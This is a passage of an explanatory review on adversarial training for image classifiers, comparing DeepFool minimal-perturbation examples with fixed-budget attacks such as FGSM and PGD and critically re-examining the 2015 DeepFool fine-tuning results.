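# Adversarial training on minimal-perturbation examples: does DeepFool-generated data make models more robust?

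## What are a minimal perturbation and a fixed budget?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. With images, the change is often too small for a person to notice, but it can make a network label a picture of a whale as a turtle. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on such examples with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, still describe it as the leading defence.

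There is less agreement about which adversarial examples to train on. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that alters a classifier's answer. They reported that a few extra rounds of training on DeepFool examples made image classifiers harder to fool, while the same training on larger, cruder perturbations could make them easier to fool. How much this finding matters depends on the comparison. A network trained on DeepFool examples may well be more robust than an undefended network or one trained on the cruder perturbations, and still be less robust than one trained against the most damaging change of a fixed size.

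### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input x, here an image represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, so crossing it changes the answer.

The margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to that boundary. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) define it as the length of the shortest perturbation that produces an error, so a misclassified input has a margin of zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance to any change of answer, so a misclassified input has a positive distance too. The two definitions agree for correctly classified inputs.

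Nearly all the evidence comes from three image collections. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, also in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images for testing.

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value. Researchers commonly measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε means that the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

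The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values per pixel, which researchers usually scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both, so it is the smaller change under ℓ2 but about thirty times as large as the other under ℓ∞.

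Work on minimal perturbations mostly uses the ℓ2 norm because its geometry is simple. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) point out in *SuperDeepFool* that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle and that its length is the distance to the boundary. They also admit that an attacker with an ℓ2 limit is not very realistic, at least for images. Carlini and colleagues concede the same about ℓp limits in general, but they think a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks.

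### The two attack problems

An attacker can fix the error and economise on size, or fix the size and do as much harm as possible. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write out both problems. A minimal-perturbation attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the classifier gets x + δ wrong

and a fixed-budget attack tries to solve

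maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, ε is the budget, and L is the loss, which training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Both problems also require pixel values to stay in their valid range.

A small example shows the difference. Take a linear classifier with two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, positive for the correct class, and let the weight vector w have length 1. Suppose f(x) = 0.6 for some input. Its ℓ2 margin is then 0.6, and the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for linear classifiers, δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖², yields the minimal perturbation directly: a step of length 0.6 straight at the boundary. The fixed-budget attack steps in the same direction and stops when it has used up its budget. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−f)), the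 results are these:

| Attack | Length of δ | Score afterwards | Loss afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.44 | correct |
| Fixed budget, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | correct |
| Minimal perturbation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | tie |
| Fixed budget, ε = 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.91 | wrong |

With a budget of 0.3, the fixed-budget attack halves the score but fails, as any attack of that size must. With a budget of 1, it ends up 0.4 beyond the boundary. The minimal attack returns the same point in both cases because its problem doesn't depend on ε. That point lies exactly on the boundary, so practical attacks go slightly further to cause an error. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the two attacks can move the input in different directions.

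Finding the closest adversarial example is harder than finding one within a fixed budget. Rony and colleagues explain that an attack can enforce a limit on ‖δ‖ by shrinking any δ that grows too long, but no such simple correction makes a classifier err. The C&W attack, a strong minimal-perturbation method by Carlini and Wagner, combines the two aims, a small δ and a misclassification, using a weight C, and must search for a good C for each image. On MNIST the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, and the full search took about 54,000 gradient computations, which makes the attack impractical for training. DeepFool needs far less computation because it treats the classifier as linear around the current point and repeats the calculation above a few times.

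### FGSM and PGD

The best-known fixed-budget attack is also the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss responds to each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more. For a deep network, FGSM is an approximation that relies on the loss rising linearly out to ε. It often works well. For example, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

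Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The step size is α, and here x is the current point and x′ the next. The projection Π trims any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point inside the allowed ball. For training on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The extra steps make the attack stronger. Their defended CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD with the same budget.

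### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. At each training step, PGD perturbs a batch of images against the current network, which then updates its parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. If the inner maximum is small enough, the formula guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. PGD only approximates that maximum, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as the attack. Training on FGSM examples uses the same formula but approximates the inner maximum with a single step. At large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples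 FGSM generates and showed no robustness to PGD.

Training on minimal examples changes only the inner step, replacing the δ that maximises the loss within ε with the shortest δ that causes an error. For the earlier input with margin 0.6, minimal training uses the point at distance 0.6. Fixed-budget training would use a point well past the boundary at ε = 1, and a point the model already gets right at ε = 0.3. Ding and colleagues studied fixed-budget training with a loss equal to the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. They proved that it increases the margin itself when ε equals the margin, and a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller. When ε is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so the margin may not change.

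In practice the two methods differ less than this, because minimal training usually has a budget too. Rony and colleagues, who trained on examples from their own minimal attack, DDN, capped the length of every perturbation, at 1 for CIFAR-10. With a cap of 0.3, the linear example above would give the same training point under either method. The methods therefore differ mainly on inputs whose margin is smaller than the cap. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their version lacks the theoretical guarantee of the min-max problem. A low loss at the nearest boundary point does not rule out a high loss elsewhere within the budget. They reply that PGD training is also an approximation, so the two have to be compared empirically.

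Studies also differ in when they introduce adversarial examples. Fine-tuning starts from a network already trained on clean images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) at half the earlier learning rate. Rony and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs on clean images and then 30 on adversarial ones, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained theirs for 200 and then 60. Training from scratch, as Ding and colleagues did, starts from random parameters and uses adversarial examples from the outset. Fine-tuning in these studies therefore ranges from five to 60 adversarial epochs, and a result from a short run may not hold for a long one.

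Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same perturbed training set for all five epochs, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues kept generating new examples against the current version of the model, as PGD training does. This difference matters a good deal for minimal perturbations, because an example is minimal only for the network used to generate it. Suppose training increases the margin from 0.6 to 0.9. The stored example is now 0.3 inside the correct region, so the network classifies it correctly, while a new example would lie on the new boundary.

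### Two ways to score robustness

Carlini and colleagues describe two common measures of robustness, which correspond to the two attack problems. The first is the average or median length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The DeepFool paper uses a measure of this type, ρ_adv, which divides the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image and averages the ratios. A ρ_adv of 0.02 means that the perturbation's norm is, on average, 2% of the image's. The second measure is the model's worst-case performance within a fixed budget, usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated ε.

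A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is on either measure, because it misses errors within the budget or overestimates the distance to the nearest error. The standard precaution when measuring robust accuracy is to use AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

The budgets are conventions. Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and many later papers kept those values. The larger budget is workable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white, so a digit stays legible under changes that would ruin a photograph. Even on MNIST, a budget above 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could turn any image a uniform grey.

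Both scores can be read from a single curve that shows, for every ε, the share of inputs whose margin exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this the robustness–perturbation curve. Robust accuracy is its height at one chosen ε. The median smallest perturbation is the ε at which the curve falls to one half, and the mean is the area under it. A minimal-perturbation attack estimates the whole curve in one run because it returns a distance for every input, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each ε.

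Two such curves can cross, in which case the models' ranking depends on ε. For example, model A might have a margin of 0.2 on 60% of inputs and 2 on the rest, while model B has a margin of 0.6 on every input. A has the higher mean margin (0.92 against 0.6), but B has the higher median (0.6 against 0.2). At ε = 0.5, B scores 100% and A scores 40%. At ε = 1, A still scores 40%, but B scores 0%.

Crossings also occur between real models. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training had the lowest error of the four at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). The error of another method, which trains on a robust loss, rose from 43% to 73% over the same range. Changing only the training budget can also produce a crossing. In experiments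 by Ding and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 8/255 was more accurate than one trained at 16/255 under a 4/255 attack (67.7% against 58.0%), but less accurate under a 16/255 attack (12.3% against 22.7%).

Most comparisons still use only one point on the curve. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the standard benchmark value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

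## How does DeepFool find a perturbation, and how close to minimal is it?

DeepFool repeatedly approximates a neural network as a linear classifier and applies the formula for the smallest perturbation in the linear case. How close the result comes to the true minimum depends on how accurate the approximations are, and this varies a good deal between networks.

### From a linear score to a network

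Take the two-class linear score f(x) = w·x + b again, but let the weight vector w have any length. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when f(x + r) = 0, which means that

w·r = −f(x)

Many perturbations satisfy this equation. For a given length of r, the score changes most when r points along w (or directly against it), and the change is then ‖w‖‖r‖. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length must be a multiple of w. Putting r = cw into the equation gives c = −f(x)/‖w‖², so

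r = −f(x)w/‖w‖²

If f(x) = 0.6 and ‖w‖ = 2, the boundary is 0.3 away. A steeper score brings it closer.

In a network, the gradient ∇f takes the place of w, but it changes from point to point. At the current point xᵢ, DeepFool uses the score and gradient there to predict where the score will reach zero, and moves by

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

It then recomputes both and repeats until the network's answer changes. It returns the sum of the steps as the perturbation. With a single input value, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that fewer than three iterations were usually enough. The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so the researchers multiplied the total by 1.02. This lengthens a perturbation of length 0.3 to 0.306, which is normally enough to change the answer.

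When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can stop at a boundary point that isn't the closest one. Suppose an input has two values, u and v, both starting at 0, and the score is f = 1 − u − uv. At the start the score is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0). The score there is 0, so the search ends after one step with a perturbation of length 1. But the boundary also passes through (0.72, 0.38), which is only 0.82 from the start. DeepFool misses this point because v has no effect on the score while u is 0, so the first step changes only u.

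Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations.

### Several classes, and the ℓ∞ version

With more than two classes, the original class has a boundary with each of the others. For each other class k, DeepFool computes the score gap f′ₖ (class k's score minus the original class's score) and the gradient of that gap, w′ₖ. It estimates the distance to the boundary as |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖ and steps towards the boundary with the smallest estimate.

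The nearest class need not be the runner-up. Suppose a linear classifier gives class A a score of 3, class B a score of 2 and class C a score of 1.5, and the input again has two values:

| Rival | Size of score gap | Weight difference w′ | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (3, 4) | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
| C | 1.5 | (0, 10) | 1.5/10 = 0.15 | 1.5/10 = 0.15 |

C is nearer under the ℓ2 norm, even though its score is lower, because its gap is 1.5 times as wide but can close twice as fast. DeepFool would therefore add (0, 0.15) to the input. In a network, it repeats the comparison at every step, so the target class can change between steps.

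This comparison needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the same problem with their attack, FAB, which also looks for the nearest linearised boundary. Their version that needs less computation targets one chosen class at a time.

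The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool uses a different distance. If an attacker can change every value by up to t, the best choice is to change each one by exactly t in whichever direction helps. That closes the gap by t times the sum of the absolute weight differences, written ‖w′‖₁. The distance is therefore |f′|/‖w′‖₁, and the step is

r = (|f′|/‖w′‖₁) · sign(w′)

In the table, this makes B the nearer class because both of its weights now count in full. Like FGSM's step, this one changes every pixel value by the same amount, but DeepFool calculates that amount for each image instead of using a fixed ε.

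### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS. Like C&W, the older attack must search for the right weight between its two aims. The table gives ρ_adv, the average size of the perturbation relative to the image, with the time per image in brackets. LeNet is a small early convolutional network, and NIN ("Network in Network") is a somewhat later one.

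| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
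| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The comparison with FGSM favors DeepFool. FGSM used one ε for all images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so images near the boundary were changed much more than necessary. The table also gives perturbation sizes in the ℓ2 norm, although FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack. When the researchers used the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool instead, the gap narrowed. On NIN, for example, FGSM's perturbations were three times as large as DeepFool's (0.024 against 0.008), compared with about five times in the table.

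The L-BFGS attack is a better comparison because it also looks for a small perturbation for each image. DeepFool's perturbations were smaller on all four networks, though only slightly on NIN, where DeepFool was at least 45 times as fast. This was good evidence that DeepFool improved on the attacks that existed in 2015, but not that its perturbations were minimal, since both attacks might have missed smaller ones that also cause errors.

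### Testing whether the perturbations are minimal

Finding the true minimum is NP-hard, and exact solvers can handle only small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) used one such solver, MIPVerify, to check the results of ordinary attacks. The smallest perturbations found by a pool of strong attacks were on average about 4% larger than the solver's on MNIST and 2% larger on CIFAR-10. The best result from several strong attacks is therefore a fair substitute for the true minimum, at least on small networks. DeepFool wasn't the strongest attack in the study, but the researchers considered its results adequate given how few model calls it needed.

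Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a team that includes DeepFool's first author, tested its perturbations in another way. A minimal ℓ2 perturbation has to meet two conditions:

1. It ends on the decision boundary, so any shorter perturbation in the same direction fails to change the answer.
2. It meets the boundary at a right angle, so it is parallel to the boundary's normal, which is the gradient of the score at that point.

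Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a perturbation can meet them at a point that is closest only among its neighbours. In the earlier two-value example, DeepFool's perturbation (1, 0) meets the first condition but fails the second. The gradient at the perturbed point is (−1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to the perturbation's line, so the cosine of the angle is 0.71 instead of the required 1.

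For the first condition, the team shrank DeepFool's perturbations for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, almost all would have stopped working after the slightest reduction. Instead, the number that still worked dropped sharply only when they had shrunk to about 90% of their original length. DeepFool's deliberate 2% overshoot is too small to explain this. The likelier cause is that the algorithm stops at the first misclassified point, which may already be some way past the boundary.

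For the second condition, they measured the cosine between each perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.89 on LeNet (an angle of about 27 degrees), but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 (82 degrees) and 0.21 on a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers (78 degrees). On the two larger networks, the perturbations were closer to parallel with the boundary than perpendicular to it. Some of this may be a side effect of the overshoot, because the gradient past the boundary can differ from the gradient on it. But the cosines for the ResNet-18 were still well below 1 after they moved each perturbed image back to the boundary.

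Moving back along the same line also takes little compute, and it shows how much of the excess length comes from overshooting. On a WRN-28-10, it reduced DeepFool's median ℓ2 norm from 0.19 to 0.16. The team's own attack, SuperDeepFool (SDF), reached 0.09 with the same correction. Most of DeepFool's excess length therefore came from heading towards the wrong part of the boundary.

Croce and Hein's explanation is that each DeepFool step takes the shortest route from the current point and nothing pulls the search back towards the original image, so the steps can drift. DeepFool also ignores the valid range of pixel values while calculating a step and clips the image afterwards, which can undo part of the step. FAB corrects both faults by mixing each step with a projection from the original image and keeping pixel values in the valid range throughout. Each time it finds an adversarial example,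 it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues searching. In an ℓ∞ test on an MNIST network, Croce and Hein added their changes to DeepFool one by one, and each made the attack stronger.

### How DDN finds smaller perturbations

DDN, the attack by Rony and colleagues, separates the direction of the perturbation from its length. It begins with no perturbation and a trial length ε of 1. Each iteration then goes as follows:

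1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, scale it to a set step size, and add it to the perturbation. This turns the perturbation towards a direction that raises the loss.
2. If the network already misclassifies the current image, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, add it to the original image, and clip any pixel values that fall outside the valid range.

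The attack continues after its first success and returns the shortest successful perturbation it finds. Its step size shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run. Because it measures every trial length from the original image, the search can't drift away from that image as DeepFool's can. Once the sphere of radius ε just touches the boundary, the gradient points in the same direction as the perturbation, as the right-angle condition requires, so further steps no longer turn it. The perturbed image then alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of length changes shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975.

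DDN runs for a fixed number of iterations, each with one gradient computation. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, its median perturbation was 0.133 after 100 gradients and 0.132 after 1,000. DeepFool's was 0.150 after 25 gradients. The C&W attack needed about 36,000 gradients to reach 0.145.

### How SDF finds smaller perturbations

SDF keeps DeepFool's steps and adds a correction to their direction. In its standard form it works like this:

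1. Run DeepFool until it finds a misclassified point x̃.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the score difference between the new class and the original class at x̃. This estimates the direction of the boundary's normal.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along w, by moving to x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w/‖w‖²)w, where x₀ is the original image.
4. If the network classifies this new point correctly, return to step 1 and continue from there. If it doesn't, stop.

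In the earlier example, with f = 1 − u − uv, DeepFool first returned (1, 0), where w points along (1, 1), ignoring sign. The projection moves this point to (0.5, 0.5), which is on the correct side of the boundary with a score of 0.25. Another DeepFool step reaches (0.65, 0.55), just past the boundary and 0.85 from the start. A second round of projection and DeepFool gives (0.76, 0.32), at a distance of 0.82, which matches the true minimum to two decimal places.

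Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. Plain DeepFool produced perturbations with a median norm of 0.15, using 14 gradients. Projecting once after every step reduced the norm to 0.13 with 22 gradients, and projecting three times after every step gave 0.14 with 26. Running DeepFool until it crossed the boundary and then projecting once gave the smallest norm, 0.10, with 32 gradients. The team suspects that repeated projections undo some of DeepFool's progress, because each one multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient, and a long series can shrink it toward zero. They proved that each operation converges under certain conditions, but not that the combination does.

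SDF raised the cosine to 0.92 on LeNet, 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and 0.80 on the WRN-28-10. In the main comparison, on a standard WRN-28-10, SDF's perturbations had a median norm of 0.09 and took 25 gradients. The median was 0.26 with 14 gradients for DeepFool, 0.13 with 100 for DDN and 0.11 with 100 for FAB. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 0.19 for DeepFool on a standard WRN-28-10 and doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which figure is used, DeepFool's median norm was between two and three times SDF's.

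### Small early networks and larger modern ones

The table below lists median ℓ2 perturbation norms for networks with no adversarial training. The last column divides DeepFool's median by the smallest median from any other attack in the same comparison.

| Network | Measured by | DeepFool | Best other attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Rony and colleagues | 2.29 | 1.41 (C&W) | 1.6 |
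| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Rony and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.132 (DDN) | 1.1 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.10 (SDF) | 1.5 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Rony and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.13 (C&W) | 3.3 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.09 (SDF) | 2.9 |
| ViT-B-16 (a transformer), CIFAR-10 | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.10 (SDF) | 2.9 |
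| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.09 (SDF) | 3.4 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Rony and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.32 (DDN) | 0.8 |

DeepFool is usually much closer to the best known result on small networks than on large ones. On the small MNIST network, however, it found no adversarial example for a quarter of the images, and the median counts those failures as very large perturbations. Clipping may partly explain the failures, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can change in only one direction.

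On Inception v3, DeepFool's median was smaller than DDN's, but this doesn't establish that DeepFool was near the minimum, because Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Inception v3 takes 299-by-299-pixel colour images, so a perturbation of norm 0.27 changes each value by about an eighth of a level on average. Rounding would erase most of a change spread that thinly.

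*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) supports the result for WRN-28-10. It tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks and scored each one by its "optimality". The score compares an attack's robustness–perturbation curve with the curve produced by the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack that matches this second curve everywhere scores 100%. On an undefended WRN-28-10, DeepFool scored 67.2% with 24 backward passes (gradient computations), and DDN scored 98% with 1,000. A one-step gradient attack with a search for the smallest successful ε scored about 45%. The benchmark shares an author with DDN, but several unrelated attacks also scored above 95%. It didn't include SDF.

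DeepFool's performance also depends on the software used. Two versions scored 67.2% in this test, while a third scored 47.9% and used 1,666 backward passes. Studies that report results for "DeepFool" may therefore have used attacks of noticeably different strength.

It isn't clear why DeepFool's perturbations are further from minimal on larger networks. Curvature could be the reason, because DeepFool relies on a linear approximation, but the evidence is mixed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that a DDN-trained network had far lower curvature than a standard one (4.3 against 74, relative to the size of the gradient), and that DeepFool came closer to SDF on it, with a median perturbation size of 1.02 against SDF's 0.76. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, to a ResNet-18 also reduced the curvature, from 22.8 to 14.9, but DeepFool's median rose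 from 0.40 to 0.90 while SDF's rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. Researchers therefore can't correct DeepFool's error by a constant factor, even between two versions of the same network.

How close DeepFool's training examples are to minimal therefore depends on the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned the four small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the 2015 table, where DeepFool's perturbations were probably fairly close to minimal. On a modern residual network, a typical DeepFool example is two to three times as far from the original image as the nearest misclassified point. It is still quite near the boundary, since moving back along the same line shortened the median perturbation by only 0.03 on the WRN-28-10. A network trained on such examples learns from points close to its boundary, but many of them are far from where the smallest perturbation would cross it.

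## What did the original DeepFool fine-tuning experiment find?

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard ran their 2015 training experiment on four small networks: LeNet and a fully connected network on MNIST, and LeNet and NIN on CIFAR-10. By their own measure, five epochs of training on DeepFool examples made the networks considerably harder to fool, while five epochs on FGSM examples could make them easier to fool. The evidence that DeepFool training improved on the original networks is stronger than the evidence that FGSM training can do harm, because the experiment used a crude version of FGSM training.

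### The set-up

The researchers fine-tuned each network in three separate runs, one each on DeepFool examples, FGSM examples and the original clean images. Each run lasted five epochs at half the earlier learning rate. The two adversarial runs used only perturbed images. The clean run was a control, since a few more epochs at a lower learning rate can change a network even without adversarial examples. The researchers used DeepFool to track ρ_adv over the five epochs.

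The original DeepFool experiment used the same perturbed images in all five epochs. The paper gives no reason, but computing time may have been one. At the reported speeds, a single DeepFool pass over MNIST's 60,000 training images would take nearly two hours on LeNet, and a pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 would take about 15 hours on NIN. The older L-BFGS attack would have taken more than four weeks on the NIN set, so DeepFool's speed made this kind of training far more feasible.

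Reusing the DeepFool images probably made the training less effective, because their perturbations were minimal only for the network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also delays adversarial training until ordinary training is over, which can reduce robustness. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that delaying adversarial training for part of a 150,000-step run lowered accuracy on large perturbations by up to 4%.

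### Robustness after five epochs

Fine-tuning on DeepFool examples raised ρ_adv by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for NIN. NIN started at 0.023, so it reached roughly 0.032. The researchers plotted LeNet's progress on CIFAR-10 but gave no percentage. They reported a significant increase after one extra epoch. They were surprised that fine-tuning on FGSM examples could reduce ρ_adv below its starting value.

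Because ρ_adv is a mean, it can rise by 50% when images that were already far from the decision boundary move further away and the most vulnerable ones stay where they were. Robust accuracy at a few fixed perturbation budgets would have shown whether this had happened, but the researchers didn't report it.

The score also covers images that the network misclassifies. LeNet still misclassified about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images after DeepFool fine-tuning, and for those images a larger perturbation only means that the wrong answer is harder to change. This hardly matters on MNIST, where error rates were below 2%.

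### Test error on clean images

Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Here, fine-tuning on DeepFool examples slightly improved accuracy on all four networks, and fine-tuning on FGSM examples reduced it on all four:

| Network | Test error, clean | Test error after DeepFool | Test error after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
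| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The four values in the table's first column of figures are identical to the original networks' error rates before fine-tuning. Either five more epochs on clean images left all four rates unchanged to the last reported digit, or the column repeats the original rates. If it repeats them, the table has no control for the extra training, and some of LeNet's improvement on CIFAR-10, from 22.6% to 20.0%, could be due to the lower learning rate.

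Most of the improvements are also small. Both test sets contain 10,000 images, so NIN's gain of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 30 images. The standard error of an 11.5% error rate on 10,000 images is also about 0.3 points. The researchers reported one result per network and didn't say how much results varied between runs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network five times with different random seeds and got an error rate of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. If LeNet and the fully connected network varied that little, their gains of 0.2 points were probably real. The damage from FGSM fine-tuning is much too large to be chance. NIN, for example, got nearly 1,000 more images wrong.

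### How fair was the comparison with FGSM?

The researchers attributed FGSM's poor results to the size of its perturbations. When they compared the two attacks, they set ε for each network so that it misclassified 90% of the images after FGSM perturbed them. They gave no separate value for the training examples, so they presumably used the same one. At that setting, FGSM's perturbations had 3.5 to 5 times the norm of DeepFool's on the four networks, and on LeNet for MNIST their norm matched that of the images. The researchers argued that such images are unlikely to appear in the test data, so training on them teaches a network the wrong distribution. They compared this to data augmentation, where large transformations of the training images can also make a network less accurate.

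Other researchers got much better results from one-step training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM examples equal weight and generated new examples as the network changed. Their MNIST network's error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger version of the network, training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged the improvement on clean digits and pointed out that Goodfellow's team had changed the loss function, while their own experiment used only fine-tuning.

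Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with batches that were half clean images and half one-step adversarial examples. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They drew a different ε for each example because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value. The 2015 FGSM networks probably had this problem, since they were trained at one large ε. ρ_adv depends on the distance to the nearest misclassified point, which is usually much closer to the image than those training examples were.

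The lack of clean images is a less likely cause of the damage. Kurakin and colleagues write that earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also replaced whole batches with adversarial examples, and that adversarial training doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images in those datasets.

DeepFool therefore beat a version of FGSM training that used large perturbations and never updated them. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning on FGSM examples with perturbations about the same size as DeepFool's, so it's unclear whether DeepFool's advantage came from finding better directions or just from making smaller changes.

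### Stretching DeepFool's own perturbations

To test the size of the perturbations separately from their direction, the researchers multiplied the DeepFool perturbations by α = 1, 2 or 3 and fine-tuned a network on each set. At α = 2, a training example lies about as far beyond the boundary as the original image lay in front of it. The network became less robust as α increased.

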